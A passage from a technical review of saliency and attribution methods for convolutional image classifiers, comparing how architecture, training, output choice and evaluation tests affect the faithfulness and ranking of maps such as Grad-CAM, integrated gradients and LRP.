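|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 5% |

SmoothGrad should therefore change little when a network's gradients are already steady, help a great deal when they share a weak pattern obscured by heavy noise, and fail when they have shattered completely. The correlation between gradients at different noisy copies of the input also depends on how much noise the user adds, because very similar copies share more active neurons than the theory assumes.

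A steadier map can be less faithful. In the single-deletion test of Hesse and colleagues, SmoothGrad reduced the score of integrated gradients on ResNet-50 by three quarters and that of Input times Gradient to slightly below zero. It also lowered the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.213 to 0.102. Averaging may remove real detail along with the noise, or the noisy copies may differ too much from the images the network was trained on.

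### Noise from random initialisation

Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), measured how much the maps differ as a result. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all of them reached an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they calculated the average map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

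$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

For the plain gradient, the ratio was 0.59, so the differences between networks were about 70% larger than what the networks had in common. In one photograph of a golf ball, a single network's map and the average map highlighted areas that hardly overlapped. The ratio did not depend on how well the networks classified the image.

| Method | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet101, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet18, Imagenette | ResNet101, Imagenette |
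|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

On ResNet101, SmoothGrad raised the ratio for CIFAR-10 but lowered it for Imagenette. However, Woerl and colleagues used only 50 images for SmoothGrad and a tenth of the validation set for integrated gradients, so some of the difference may come from the choice of images. DeepLIFT was steadier than integrated gradients on VGG19 for Imagenette but not on ResNet18, so the ranking again changed with the network, though that VGG19 also used softplus instead of ReLU.

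To separate the effects of design choices, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small convolutional networks of each design on pictures of clothing, varying the number of layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128. Gradients were steadier in wider networks, roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, and noisier in deeper ones. Adding ReLUs or max pooling reduced this steadiness the most. The type of normalisation hardly mattered, with a ratio of 0.694 for batch normalisation and 0.702 for instance normalisation, which rescales each image separately. Giving every copy of ResNet18 the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830, so the random order of the training examples also contributes to the noise.

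Two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of an image, and a faithful method should then give them different maps, so these differences do not mean that the maps are wrong. As in other stability tests, a map that never changes would score perfectly, so Grad-CAM's high ratios do not prove that its maps are better. The noise matters most to researchers who use a network to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will grow. For them, Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many separately trained networks. Averaging thirty maps improves the ratio about 5.5-fold, but the average map no longer explains any one network.

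### Depth, width, normalisation and biases in larger networks

Hesse and colleagues directly measured faithfulness, which is different from steadiness between training runs. They started from ResNet-50 and changed one part of the design at a time. The table gives each network's ImageNet accuracy after the fine-tuning their test requires, and how the scores of most attribution methods changed.

| Network | Accuracy | Scores compared with ResNet-50 |
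|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.55% | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92% | (reference) |
| ResNet-101 | 77.90% | Lower |
| ResNet-152 | 78.78% | Lower still |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.47% | Lower for almost all methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.14% | Higher for all methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or biases | 73.28% | Higher still for almost all methods |
| VGG-16 | 72.07% | Higher |
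| ViT-B/16 | 82.74% | Lower |

Reducing depth, removing batch normalisation and removing biases each consistently improved the explanations. Hesse and colleagues repeated these three comparisons on VGG networks and got the same result. The improvement from removing biases fits the earlier finding that biases make Input times Gradient and integrated gradients disagree. The constants in batch normalisation may have the same effect, although the rescaling could be harmful too.

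Two of these results do not follow from the work on noise. Wider networks had steadier gradients in Woerl and colleagues' experiments, but their explanations were less faithful here. Batch normalisation slows shattering in untrained networks with skip connections, yet the trained networks gave better maps without it. A steady gradient can therefore fail to match the effect of deleting a patch, perhaps because the gradient describes tiny changes and a deletion is a large one.

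Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally had less faithful maps, judging each network by the best score any method achieved on it. They present this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they tested only about a dozen networks, most of them ResNet variants, so the evidence supports only a general tendency. The trade-off also depends on the design. Making ResNet-50 deeper reduced faithfulness more, relative to the accuracy gained, than making it wider.

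The best method changed along this range, though the overall rankings stayed fairly stable. Grad-CAM and its close relative XGrad-CAM tended to come first on the networks with the most faithful maps, while integrated gradients with a random baseline did best on the others. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the last layers may be enough to explain a simple network, but that explaining a complicated one requires a method that takes every layer into account.

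### Keeping the sign of the scores

Many studies discard the sign of each score and keep only its size. On ResNet-50 this made the best gradient-based methods much worse:

| Method | Signed scores | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 |
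| Input times Gradient | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Input times Gradient with SmoothGrad | -0.005 | 0.065 |

The sign matters because positive and negative evidence can cancel. If one half of a patch adds 3 to the logit and the other half subtracts 3, deleting the patch should leave the logit unchanged, and the signed scores add up to 0. The absolute values add up to 6, which makes the patch look important. Where the signs are unreliable, as they seem to be for Input times Gradient on this network, discarding them helps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) similarly reports that methods using a single gradient depend on absolute values, and that methods integrating gradients depend on them less.

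Step-by-step deletion gave the opposite result for integrated gradients, with 0.162 for signed scores and 0.264 for absolute values. Hesse and colleagues traced this to the usual practice of computing one map for the intact image and still using it after most of the image has been deleted. When they computed a new map after every deletion, the signed versions of integrated gradients and Input times Gradient became the best methods. Signs seem to be more informative about small changes to an image than about large ones.

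### BagNet and B-cos networks

The highest scores came from two networks whose design makes them easier to explain. BagNet-33 gives each small patch of the image its own class scores and averages them, so the patch scores already form an attribution map. It scored 0.797, compared with 0.255 for the best method on ResNet-50, but its accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower. The test also suits BagNet unusually well, because deleting one square affects only the patches that overlap it. BagNet therefore has little of the interaction between distant regions that a single-deletion test cannot measure.

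B-cos networks keep a conventional layout but change what each neuron computes. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum equals the length of its weights $w$ times the length of its input $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of the weights at 1 and raise the size of the cosine to a power $B$:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \lVert x\rVert\,\lvert\cos(x,w)\rvert^{B}\,\operatorname{sgn}(\cos(x,w))$$

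For example, the input $x = (3, 4)$ has length 5. With $B = 2$, weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$ point in the same direction as the input and give the maximum output of 5. Weights of $(1, 0)$ have a cosine of 0.6 with the input and give 1.8, whereas an ordinary neuron would give 3. A neuron can therefore respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, and training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images of a class.

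The explanation comes from the same formula. For a given input, each layer is equivalent to a weight matrix scaled by the cosines. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix $W(x)$, and the network's output is exactly $W(x)\,x$. Multiplying a class's row of $W(x)$ by the input, feature by feature, gives each feature's contribution, and these contributions add up to the output for that class. This resembles Input times Gradient, but $W(x)$ is not the gradient, because it leaves out how the cosines change with the input.

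An ordinary ReLU network also reduces to a linear function around each input, but Böhle and colleagues note that this function is hard for people to interpret. To keep the B-cos summary exact, they remove ReLU, max pooling and batch normalisation from the converted networks. They also store each colour with its opposite, so that a black pixel is not zero in every channel and can receive a score.

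In tests by Hesse and colleagues, a B-cos version of ResNet-50 scored 0.314 with an accuracy of 75.81%, about one percentage point below the ordinary version. It lost far less accuracy than BagNet did, but its score also improved less. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the design to transformers. BagNet and B-cos both require training a new network, so neither helps to explain an existing one.

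### Adversarially robust networks

Training can change the maps even if the architecture stays the same. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly after they have been slightly altered to cause mistakes. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. They applied nine attribution methods to 2,000 ImageNet photographs that both versions of an architecture classified correctly. They left out photographs in which the object filled more than half of the frame, which made it easy to locate.

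Robust training improved localisation for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect over many combinations of present and absent features. It made no significant difference to Grad-CAM or to methods that alter the image, such as RISE, which records how the output changes when thousands of random masks cover the image. The benefit therefore seems specific to methods that carry the gradient all the way to the pixels. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) describes earlier work that links stable predictions to stable maps through a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

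Better localisation may come from a change in the network rather than a more faithful map. If robust training makes a network rely more on the object and less on fine texture elsewhere, a correct map will also move towards the object. Robust training also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 76.15% for the standard ResNet-50 to 56.25% for the robust one. Two further ResNet-50s, trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, had about 77% accuracy and localised objects better than the standard network, though not as well as the fully robust one.

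Across the ten ordinary and robust networks, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the three best methods on all four tests. The table shows the median computing time per image and the results of one test, the percentage of images in which a box drawn around the highlighted area matches the human-drawn box well enough.

| Method | Matching boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 62.3% | 0.03 s |
| Extremal Perturbation | 59.1% | 32 s |
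| RISE | 56.7% | 8.5 s |
| Plain gradient | 47.0% | 0.03 s |
| LIME | 45.5% | 7.2 s |
| Integrated gradients | 45.0% | 0.2 s |
| SHAP | 42.6% | 1.1 s |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 31.6% | 7.5 s |

Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for any convolutional network because it is both accurate and fast. But its box score varied by 14 percentage points between networks, compared with 7 or less for every other method, so a good average does not guarantee a good result on a particular model. The recommendation also relies heavily on localisation, because the other two tests were misleading.

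In those tests, deletion and insertion, robust networks did better than ordinary ones in deletion for every group of methods and worse in insertion, even where the maps looked almost the same. This happened because robust networks give lower probabilities to begin with, for example 0.56 on average for ResNet-50 instead of 0.89. Lower probabilities reduce the score in both tests, which helps in deletion and hurts in insertion. The rank correlation between a network's average confidence and its average deletion score was 0.88. This is the calibration problem described earlier, and here it was large enough to determine which networks did better. It also affected the comparison of architectures, since AlexNet came first in deletion and last in both localisation tests.

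### The same probabilities with different gradients

A gradient map of a logit can change even when none of the network's probabilities do. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were:

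$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. Suppose a classifier with features $a$ and $b$ has logits $S_A = 2a$ and $S_B = 2b$. Adding $g = 5b - 2a$ to both gives $5b$ and $7b - 2a$. The difference between the logits is still $2a - 2b$, so the two classifiers make the same predictions on every input. But the gradient of the first logit has changed from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 5)$, so its map now marks only $b$ instead of only $a$.

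This does not contradict implementation invariance, because the two classifiers have different logits. A deletion test that uses logits would not reveal the problem. At $a = b = 1$, setting $a$ to zero lowers the first classifier's logit for A by 2, while setting $b$ to zero lowers the second's by 5, so each map agrees with the deletion test for its own classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring deletion by the change in probabilities or accuracy.

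*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that VGG19 can be deliberately altered so that heatmaps computed from the logits highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities are unchanged.

Explaining the difference between two logits, or the logarithm of a probability, removes the dependence on $g$. In the example, the gradient of $S_A - S_B$ is $(2, -2)$ for both classifiers. Gradients of the probabilities themselves shrink towards zero as the network becomes certain, and small disturbances can then dominate the map. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, can greatly change its gradient. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

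It is not clear from the measurements which output to explain. Hesse and colleagues found that almost every method scored higher on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 when it explained the logit, but their test also measures how deletion changes the logit, which favours logit explanations. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* found that integration-based methods did better with logits, while Grad-CAM and related methods did better with probabilities. Results for single-gradient methods fluctuated.

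Since logit gradients could be arbitrary, Srinivas and Fleuret asked why they usually look meaningful. They hypothesised that each logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient points towards features common in that class. They tested this with four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one normally, one to strengthen this property, one to weaken it, and one with a penalty on large gradients.

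The researchers then removed the pixels that each network's gradient ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. The strengthened and penalised networks kept the most accuracy and the weakened one kept the least. Because some networks might tolerate missing pixels better than others, the researchers also tested the ordinary network on images with pixels removed according to each of the four networks' maps. It kept more accuracy with the maps from the strengthened and penalised networks than with its own.

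The networks all had the same architecture, so training caused the differences. But if another network's gradient predicts a network's behaviour better than its own does, the map probably describes the images as much as the network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise either not using logit gradients for explanation or using them only on networks trained in one of the two helpful ways. They prove that logit gradients can mislead but not that they usually do, so their advice goes further than their argument. Both kinds of training also reduced accuracy, from 78.0% to 76.6% with the gradient penalty and to 72.2% with the strengthened property.

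### Training only the final layer

The freedom to shift logits matters in practice when people adapt existing networks, commonly by keeping a pre-trained network fixed and training only a new final layer. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) compared two losses for training that layer. The usual cross-entropy loss passes the logits through softmax, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the loss. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, so raising the logits of the wrong classes increases the loss.

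Gairola and colleagues first showed how much the shift can matter. They added the same set of weights to every class in a final layer, which left all its predictions unchanged. They then joined photographs of different classes into a grid and measured the share of positive scores on the photograph of the class they were explaining. For LRP, the share was 65.7% with one of the two equivalent layers and 11.9% with the other.

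Next they trained final layers with each loss on fixed ResNet-50 networks. The pre-training had used either unlabelled images (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO) or images with captions (CLIP). The grid scores for LRP were:

| Pre-training | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

Integrated gradients and LIME also improved, and the choice of loss mattered more than the method of pre-training. The reported accuracies for the two losses usually differed by about one percentage point or less. Anyone benchmarking these networks without controlling for the final layer could easily mistake that layer's effect for an effect of architecture or pre-training.

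On conventional networks, Input times Gradient and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently. Gairola and colleagues attribute the Input times Gradient result to shattered gradients, since a better final layer cannot remove noise that arises in earlier layers. On B-cos networks, whose maps are less noisy, Input times Gradient did improve. For Grad-CAM, they cite earlier evidence that the method often highlights the background in networks pre-trained without labels.

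The gains also depended on the test. When Gairola and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels from images for conventional networks, only LRP consistently did better with binary cross-entropy, and results for the other methods were mixed. On vision transformers, one method's grid score rose by 15.7 percentage points, but the share of its scores inside human-drawn boxes on ordinary photographs rose by only one or two. Maps score well on the grid test when they separate one class from another, and the shift disturbs that separation, so this test shows the effect at its largest.

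Replacing the single final layer with three B-cos layers helped further. For integrated gradients on the DINO network, the grid score rose from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Three conventional layers lowered the grid score on ImageNet, so the improvement did not come from extra layers alone. The new layers make up about a tenth of the network's parameters, so training them takes much less computation than training a B-cos network from scratch. However, they produce a new classifier, so its maps cannot explain decisions the old one has already made.

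## Rankings measured on convolutional networks

Depth, normalisation and training all affect how faithful a map is, but they could affect every method equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Finding out whether the ranking changes requires running the same methods and tests on several networks. Duan and colleagues did this in their benchmark, Meta-Rank, for five methods, including DeepLIFT, LRP and Guided Grad-CAM.

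### The Meta-Rank benchmark

Meta-Rank does not cover every combination of its six networks and four datasets.

| Dataset | Networks |
|---|---|
| NWPU-RESISC45, images of the ground from above | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B2, DenseNet-121 |
| Food-101, photographs of dishes | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 |
| Places365, photographs of scenes | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 |

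Duan and colleagues test each of these 13 pairs twice, once deleting the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant first, which gives 26 cases. In each case they measure the network's accuracy as they delete more pixels, then rank the eight methods by the area under the resulting curve.

They then calculated rank correlations between cases that differed in only one respect, using the three networks and three datasets that they had tested in every combination. Three pairs of networks, three datasets and two deletion orders give 18 comparisons between networks, and there are also 18 between datasets. Duan and colleagues call a correlation strong above 0.8, moderate between 0.6 and 0.8, and weak below 0.6.

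| What differs between the two cases | Comparisons | Correlations above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Deletion order | 9 | 0 |

Only two correlations between networks were strong, both between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101. Rankings from opposite deletion orders never correlated above 0.8, even though reversing the order changes neither the network nor the maps. Some of the disagreement between cases must therefore come from the test itself.

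When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the rankings of individual methods varied widely across networks and datasets. On ImageNet, LRP came last on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided backpropagation did very well on VGG-19 with ImageNet but came third from last on the same network with Food-101. On Food-101, integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM were about equal on ResNet-18 but far apart on VGG-19.

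The LRP result may not apply to every version of LRP. On ReLU networks, LRP's epsilon rule gives the same map as Input times Gradient, so the two methods would have scored almost the same if Meta-Rank had used that rule. Their scores were far apart, so Meta-Rank's LRP probably used other rules or treated some layers differently.

Duan and colleagues also repeated the test with ROAD, which fills deleted pixels from their neighbours, to check whether better filling would make the rankings agree. They used ResNet-18 on NWPU-RESISC45 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, in both deletion orders, and again no correlation exceeded 0.8. In four of the six possible comparisons, both the network and the dataset differed, so this check gives little evidence about the effect of either one alone.

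### What a correlation between eight methods can show

With eight methods, Spearman's formula becomes

$$r = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{84}$$

where $d_i$ is again the difference between a method's two ranks. Suppose that one method moves down the ranking and the other seven keep their order:

| Move | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three places | 12 | 0.86 |
| Four places | 20 | 0.76 |
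| From first to last | 56 | 0.33 |

A strong correlation therefore becomes moderate if just one method drops four places, and weak if that method drops from first to last. A low correlation can mean that the whole order has changed, or that one method fails on one network, as LRP does on Inception-v4.

With so few methods, two rankings can also correlate strongly by chance. Two unrelated rankings of eight items have a correlation of at least about 0.74 in absolute value 5% of the time, so a correlation of 0.7 is too low to rule out chance by the usual standard. It does not show that the rankings are unrelated, either. The 0.8 threshold describes how closely two rankings agree, and a method's performance on one network may still help predict its performance on another when the correlation is below 0.8.

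The counts suggest some stability. The value for two unrelated rankings exceeds 0.8 only about 1% of the time, so 18 comparisons should produce about 0.2 such values by chance. Duan and colleagues found two between networks and five between datasets. This is not an exact test, because the comparisons reuse the same rankings and so are not independent, but the counts are hard to explain if the rankings have nothing in common.

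A moderate correlation between rankings may reflect agreement about the worst method more than agreement about the best. If one method always came last and the other seven were in random order, the average correlation would still be 0.33. In Meta-Rank, Deconvolution nearly always comes last.

### Checkpoints and retrained networks

Rankings were much steadier within one training run. For ResNet-18 on NWPU-RESISC45, Duan and colleagues saved the network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs and ranked the methods on each saved copy. In both deletion orders, the ranking after 200 epochs had a single difference from those after 100 and 150 epochs, and differed slightly more from the ranking after 50.

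This does not show that a ranking would stay the same after retraining, because the late checkpoints were probably almost the same network. Each checkpoint continues from the weights of the one before, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, fell during the run.

A better control would be to train the same architecture several times from different random weights and rank the methods each time. If the rankings varied as much between these copies as between ResNet-18 and VGG-19, architecture would not be the explanation for the difference. Woerl and colleagues found that retraining changes individual maps a great deal, but rankings could be steadier because they average over many images. Meta-Rank reports one trained network for each pair of architecture and dataset, so it cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of a particular training run.

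Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) came closer to this control in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. They trained 20 networks, five copies each of VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and Xception, to detect the eye disease glaucoma in photographs of the retina, and applied nine attribution methods. The maps differed, though those from copies of the same architecture agreed somewhat. The copies were not fully independent, because they all started from ImageNet weights and any two shared three quarters of their training images. The study compared maps but did not rank the methods by faithfulness, so it does not fill the gap in Meta-Rank.

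### The leaderboard

Meta-Rank combines the 26 rankings into one score per method. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a share $P$ of the cases, the difference between their scores should be

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Eight methods give 28 such equations. Usually no set of scores satisfies all of them exactly, so the scores fit them only approximately. Applying the formula in reverse gives the predicted share of cases in which one method beats the next.

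| Method | Score | Predicted share of wins against the next method |
|---|---|---|
| Input times Gradient | 2.32 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 | 73% |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 | 76% |
| Plain gradient | -0.05 | 54% |
| LRP | -0.22 | 51% |
| Guided backpropagation | -0.26 | 67% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | -0.97 | 95% |
| Deconvolution | -3.97 | |

The clearest result is that deconvolution ranks last overall. It should lose to the next-worst method in about 95% of cases and to the others even more often, although LRP did worse on Inception-v4 with ImageNet. The exact size of the gap is unreliable because the formula gives an infinite difference when one method beats another in every case, and the score then depends on how the calculation handles this. Duan and colleagues attribute deconvolution's poor result to noise that builds up on the way back through the layers, but a more specific explanation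 is that the method ignores which ReLUs were active.

The first two places are much less certain. A predicted share of 56% is about 15 wins in 26 cases, barely more than half. The plain gradient, LRP and guided backpropagation are also nearly tied. The 26 cases come from only 13 sets of maps, each used in both deletion orders.

Input times Gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT form a group ahead of the other methods, but this result partly depends on the test. All three multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference, which helps them in deletion tests that replace deleted inputs with zeros, at least on linear models. In the single-deletion test of Hesse and colleagues, Input times Gradient scored below the plain gradient on ResNet-50, the opposite of their order here. But LATEC, like Meta-Rank, ranks Input times Gradient and integrated gradients close together and ahead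 of the plain gradient.

The mix of cases also affects the scores. ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19 account for 10 of the 13 pairs, so the leaderboard mostly reflects those three networks. EfficientNet-B2 normally uses swish instead of ReLU, so its results for guided backpropagation and deconvolution may be results for the plain gradient. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that deletion creates unnatural images and expect a wide range of cases to even out the resulting bias. A wide range can even out errors that differ between cases, but not a bias that all convolutional networks share.

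### Comparing methods at the same layer

A ranking can also be misleading because the methods explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM normally attributes the output to activations in the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients attributes it to the input pixels. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele removed this difference by applying every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. They treated the layers below the chosen one as preprocessing and explained only the rest.

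Rao, Böhle and Schiele first tested VGG11 and ResNet18, then added VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). Their main test, which Gairola and colleagues later used, arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid. A map that spreads attribution evenly across the grid scores 0.25, and a perfect map scores 1. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method.

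Input times Gradient and integrated gradients did poorly when applied at the input, where their positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. They did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the last convolutional layer. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in ordinary comparisons therefore comes from explaining fewer layers.

The results were similar on all seven networks. Input times Gradient and integrated gradients improved steadily towards the last layer, and Grad-CAM was poor except near the end. LRP, with rules that favour positive contributions, did well throughout. This is evidence that at least part of the ranking carries over between convolutional architectures.

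Two methods, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, did depend on the type of pooling after the last convolutional layer. All the networks except the VGG networks use global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions. Every position therefore receives the same gradient, so both methods produce flat maps at the last convolutional layer that do not distinguish the four photographs. The VGG networks use max pooling instead, which sends the gradient only to the largest values and leaves a checkerboard pattern.

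Doing well on the grid does not prove that a map is faithful, because the network processes all four photographs together, and the fur in one dog photograph may raise the score for the breed in another. Rao and colleagues built a stricter version, DiFull, in which each photograph has its own classifier with no connection to the others, so any attribution outside the correct photograph must be wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that mark every object of a class whether or not the network used it.

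Input times Gradient and integrated gradients were nearly perfect on DiFull, while Grad-CAM marked both copies of the class. To see why, suppose a feature map is 4 in the top left and bottom right corners and 0 elsewhere, and only the top left corner is connected to the output, with a gradient of 1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
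| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input times Gradient at this layer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four positions to get 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, so the disconnected corner receives as much credit as the connected one. LayerCAM, a variant that multiplies each position by its own gradient, avoids this error. DiFull is only a basic check. A method based on true gradients passes almost automatically because a disconnected pixel has zero gradient, and the test does not measure whether the scores inside the correct photograph are right.

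RISE did poorly on both tests at every layer, because pixels outside the correct photograph share random masks with pixels inside it and so receive some of the same credit. Nourelahi and colleagues ranked RISE among their three best methods, partly based on other localisation tests, so a method's rank can differ greatly even between tests of the same general kind.

### Smoothing and batch normalisation

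Rao and colleagues found that blurring a finished map can greatly improve its grid score. Blurring lets positive and negative scores cancel before the test discards the negative ones. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in the correct photograph score 5, -4, 5 and -4, and four in another photograph score 4, -5, 4 and -5. The positive scores add up to 10 and 8, so the correct photograph's share is 10/18, or about 0.56. After averaging, every pixel in the correct photograph scores 0.5 and every pixel in the other scores -0.5, so the share rises to 1.

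On VGG11, blurring improved both integrated gradients and Input times Gradient, and a wider blur helped more. Although blurred integrated gradients at the input explained the whole network, they did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. On ResNet18, blurring improved integrated gradients but not Input times Gradient.

Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which ResNet18 has and the standard VGG11 lacks. Batch normalisation centres a layer's values around zero, so their signs become nearly arbitrary. A value's sign determines whether its contribution counts as positive or negative, and the layer's biases then carry the information about which contributions help the class. When they repeated the experiment on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer systematically improved Input times Gradient. They found the same on VGG19 in their 2023 extension.

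This is stronger evidence for an effect of architecture than most comparisons between networks, because the two versions of VGG differ in only one component. It also fits the earlier result that biases make Input times Gradient differ from integrated gradients. Input times Gradient scores omit the biases' contribution to the output, so averaging them over a region may not give the region's effect. The experiment did not repeat the training runs, but the effect appeared in two sizes of VGG and matched the results on the ResNets.

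The extension also measured whether blurred maps succeeded and failed on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation across images between Grad-CAM's grid scores at the last layer and each method's grid scores at the input. Blur widths are in pixels, and the whole grid is 448 pixels wide.

| Method and network | No blur | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
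| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input times Gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input times Gradient, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Blurring brought integrated gradients much closer to Grad-CAM on VGG19, and less so on ResNet152. It made almost no difference for Input times Gradient on ResNet152. Agreement with Grad-CAM does not prove that a method is faithful, because Grad-CAM failed on DiFull. A blur this wide also removes most of the fine detail that is the usual reason for computing attributions at the pixel level. Blurring spreads some scores into neighbouring photographs too, which slightly lowered the DiFull results.

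On VGG11 and ResNet18, blurring gave better grid scores than SmoothGrad, which averaged the maps of 15 noisy copies of the input, even when SmoothGrad used the best noise level for each case. The exception was again Input times Gradient on ResNet18, where blurring did not help.

### LRP and its rules

LRP had the best grid scores of all the methods in the 2023 extension, but only with suitable rules. Rao and colleagues varied a setting called gamma, which gives extra weight to positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Suppose that a neuron with a score of 1 received contributions of 3 and -2 from two neurons below. The scores it passes down are then:

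| Gamma | Neuron that contributed 3 | Neuron that contributed -2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the epsilon rule | 3 | -2 |
| 0.25, a common choice | 2.14 | -1.14 |
| Infinite, the $z^+$ rule | 1 | 0 |

On both VGG19 and ResNet152, values up to 0.01 gave poor grid scores, especially at the input, while larger values gave good ones. A ranking entry for "LRP" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the rules used.

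The good scores come from coarse localization rather than faithfulness. Suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs that the attributions had near the output, where most methods already locate the right photograph. The map at the input inherits this location but ignores the negative contributions in the layers between. The result is also hard to reconcile with what Sixt and colleagues found on ResNet-50, where similar rules gave maps that hardly depended on the class. Part of the difference may arise because the grid images are twice as wide as a normal input, which gives the attributions more room before they mix across the whole image.

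Some LRP rules also lack implementation invariance, so they can divide the score differently in two networks that compute the same function. Merging a batch normalisation layer into the adjacent convolution, for example, can change the result. In an extreme and artificial example, Rao and colleagues added a linear layer to a DiFull network. The layer left the network's outputs unchanged but made the $z^+$ rule move nearly all the scores to disconnected photographs. Anyone comparing LRP between architectures therefore also has to specify how the software represents each network.

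### Ranking networks by the stability of their maps

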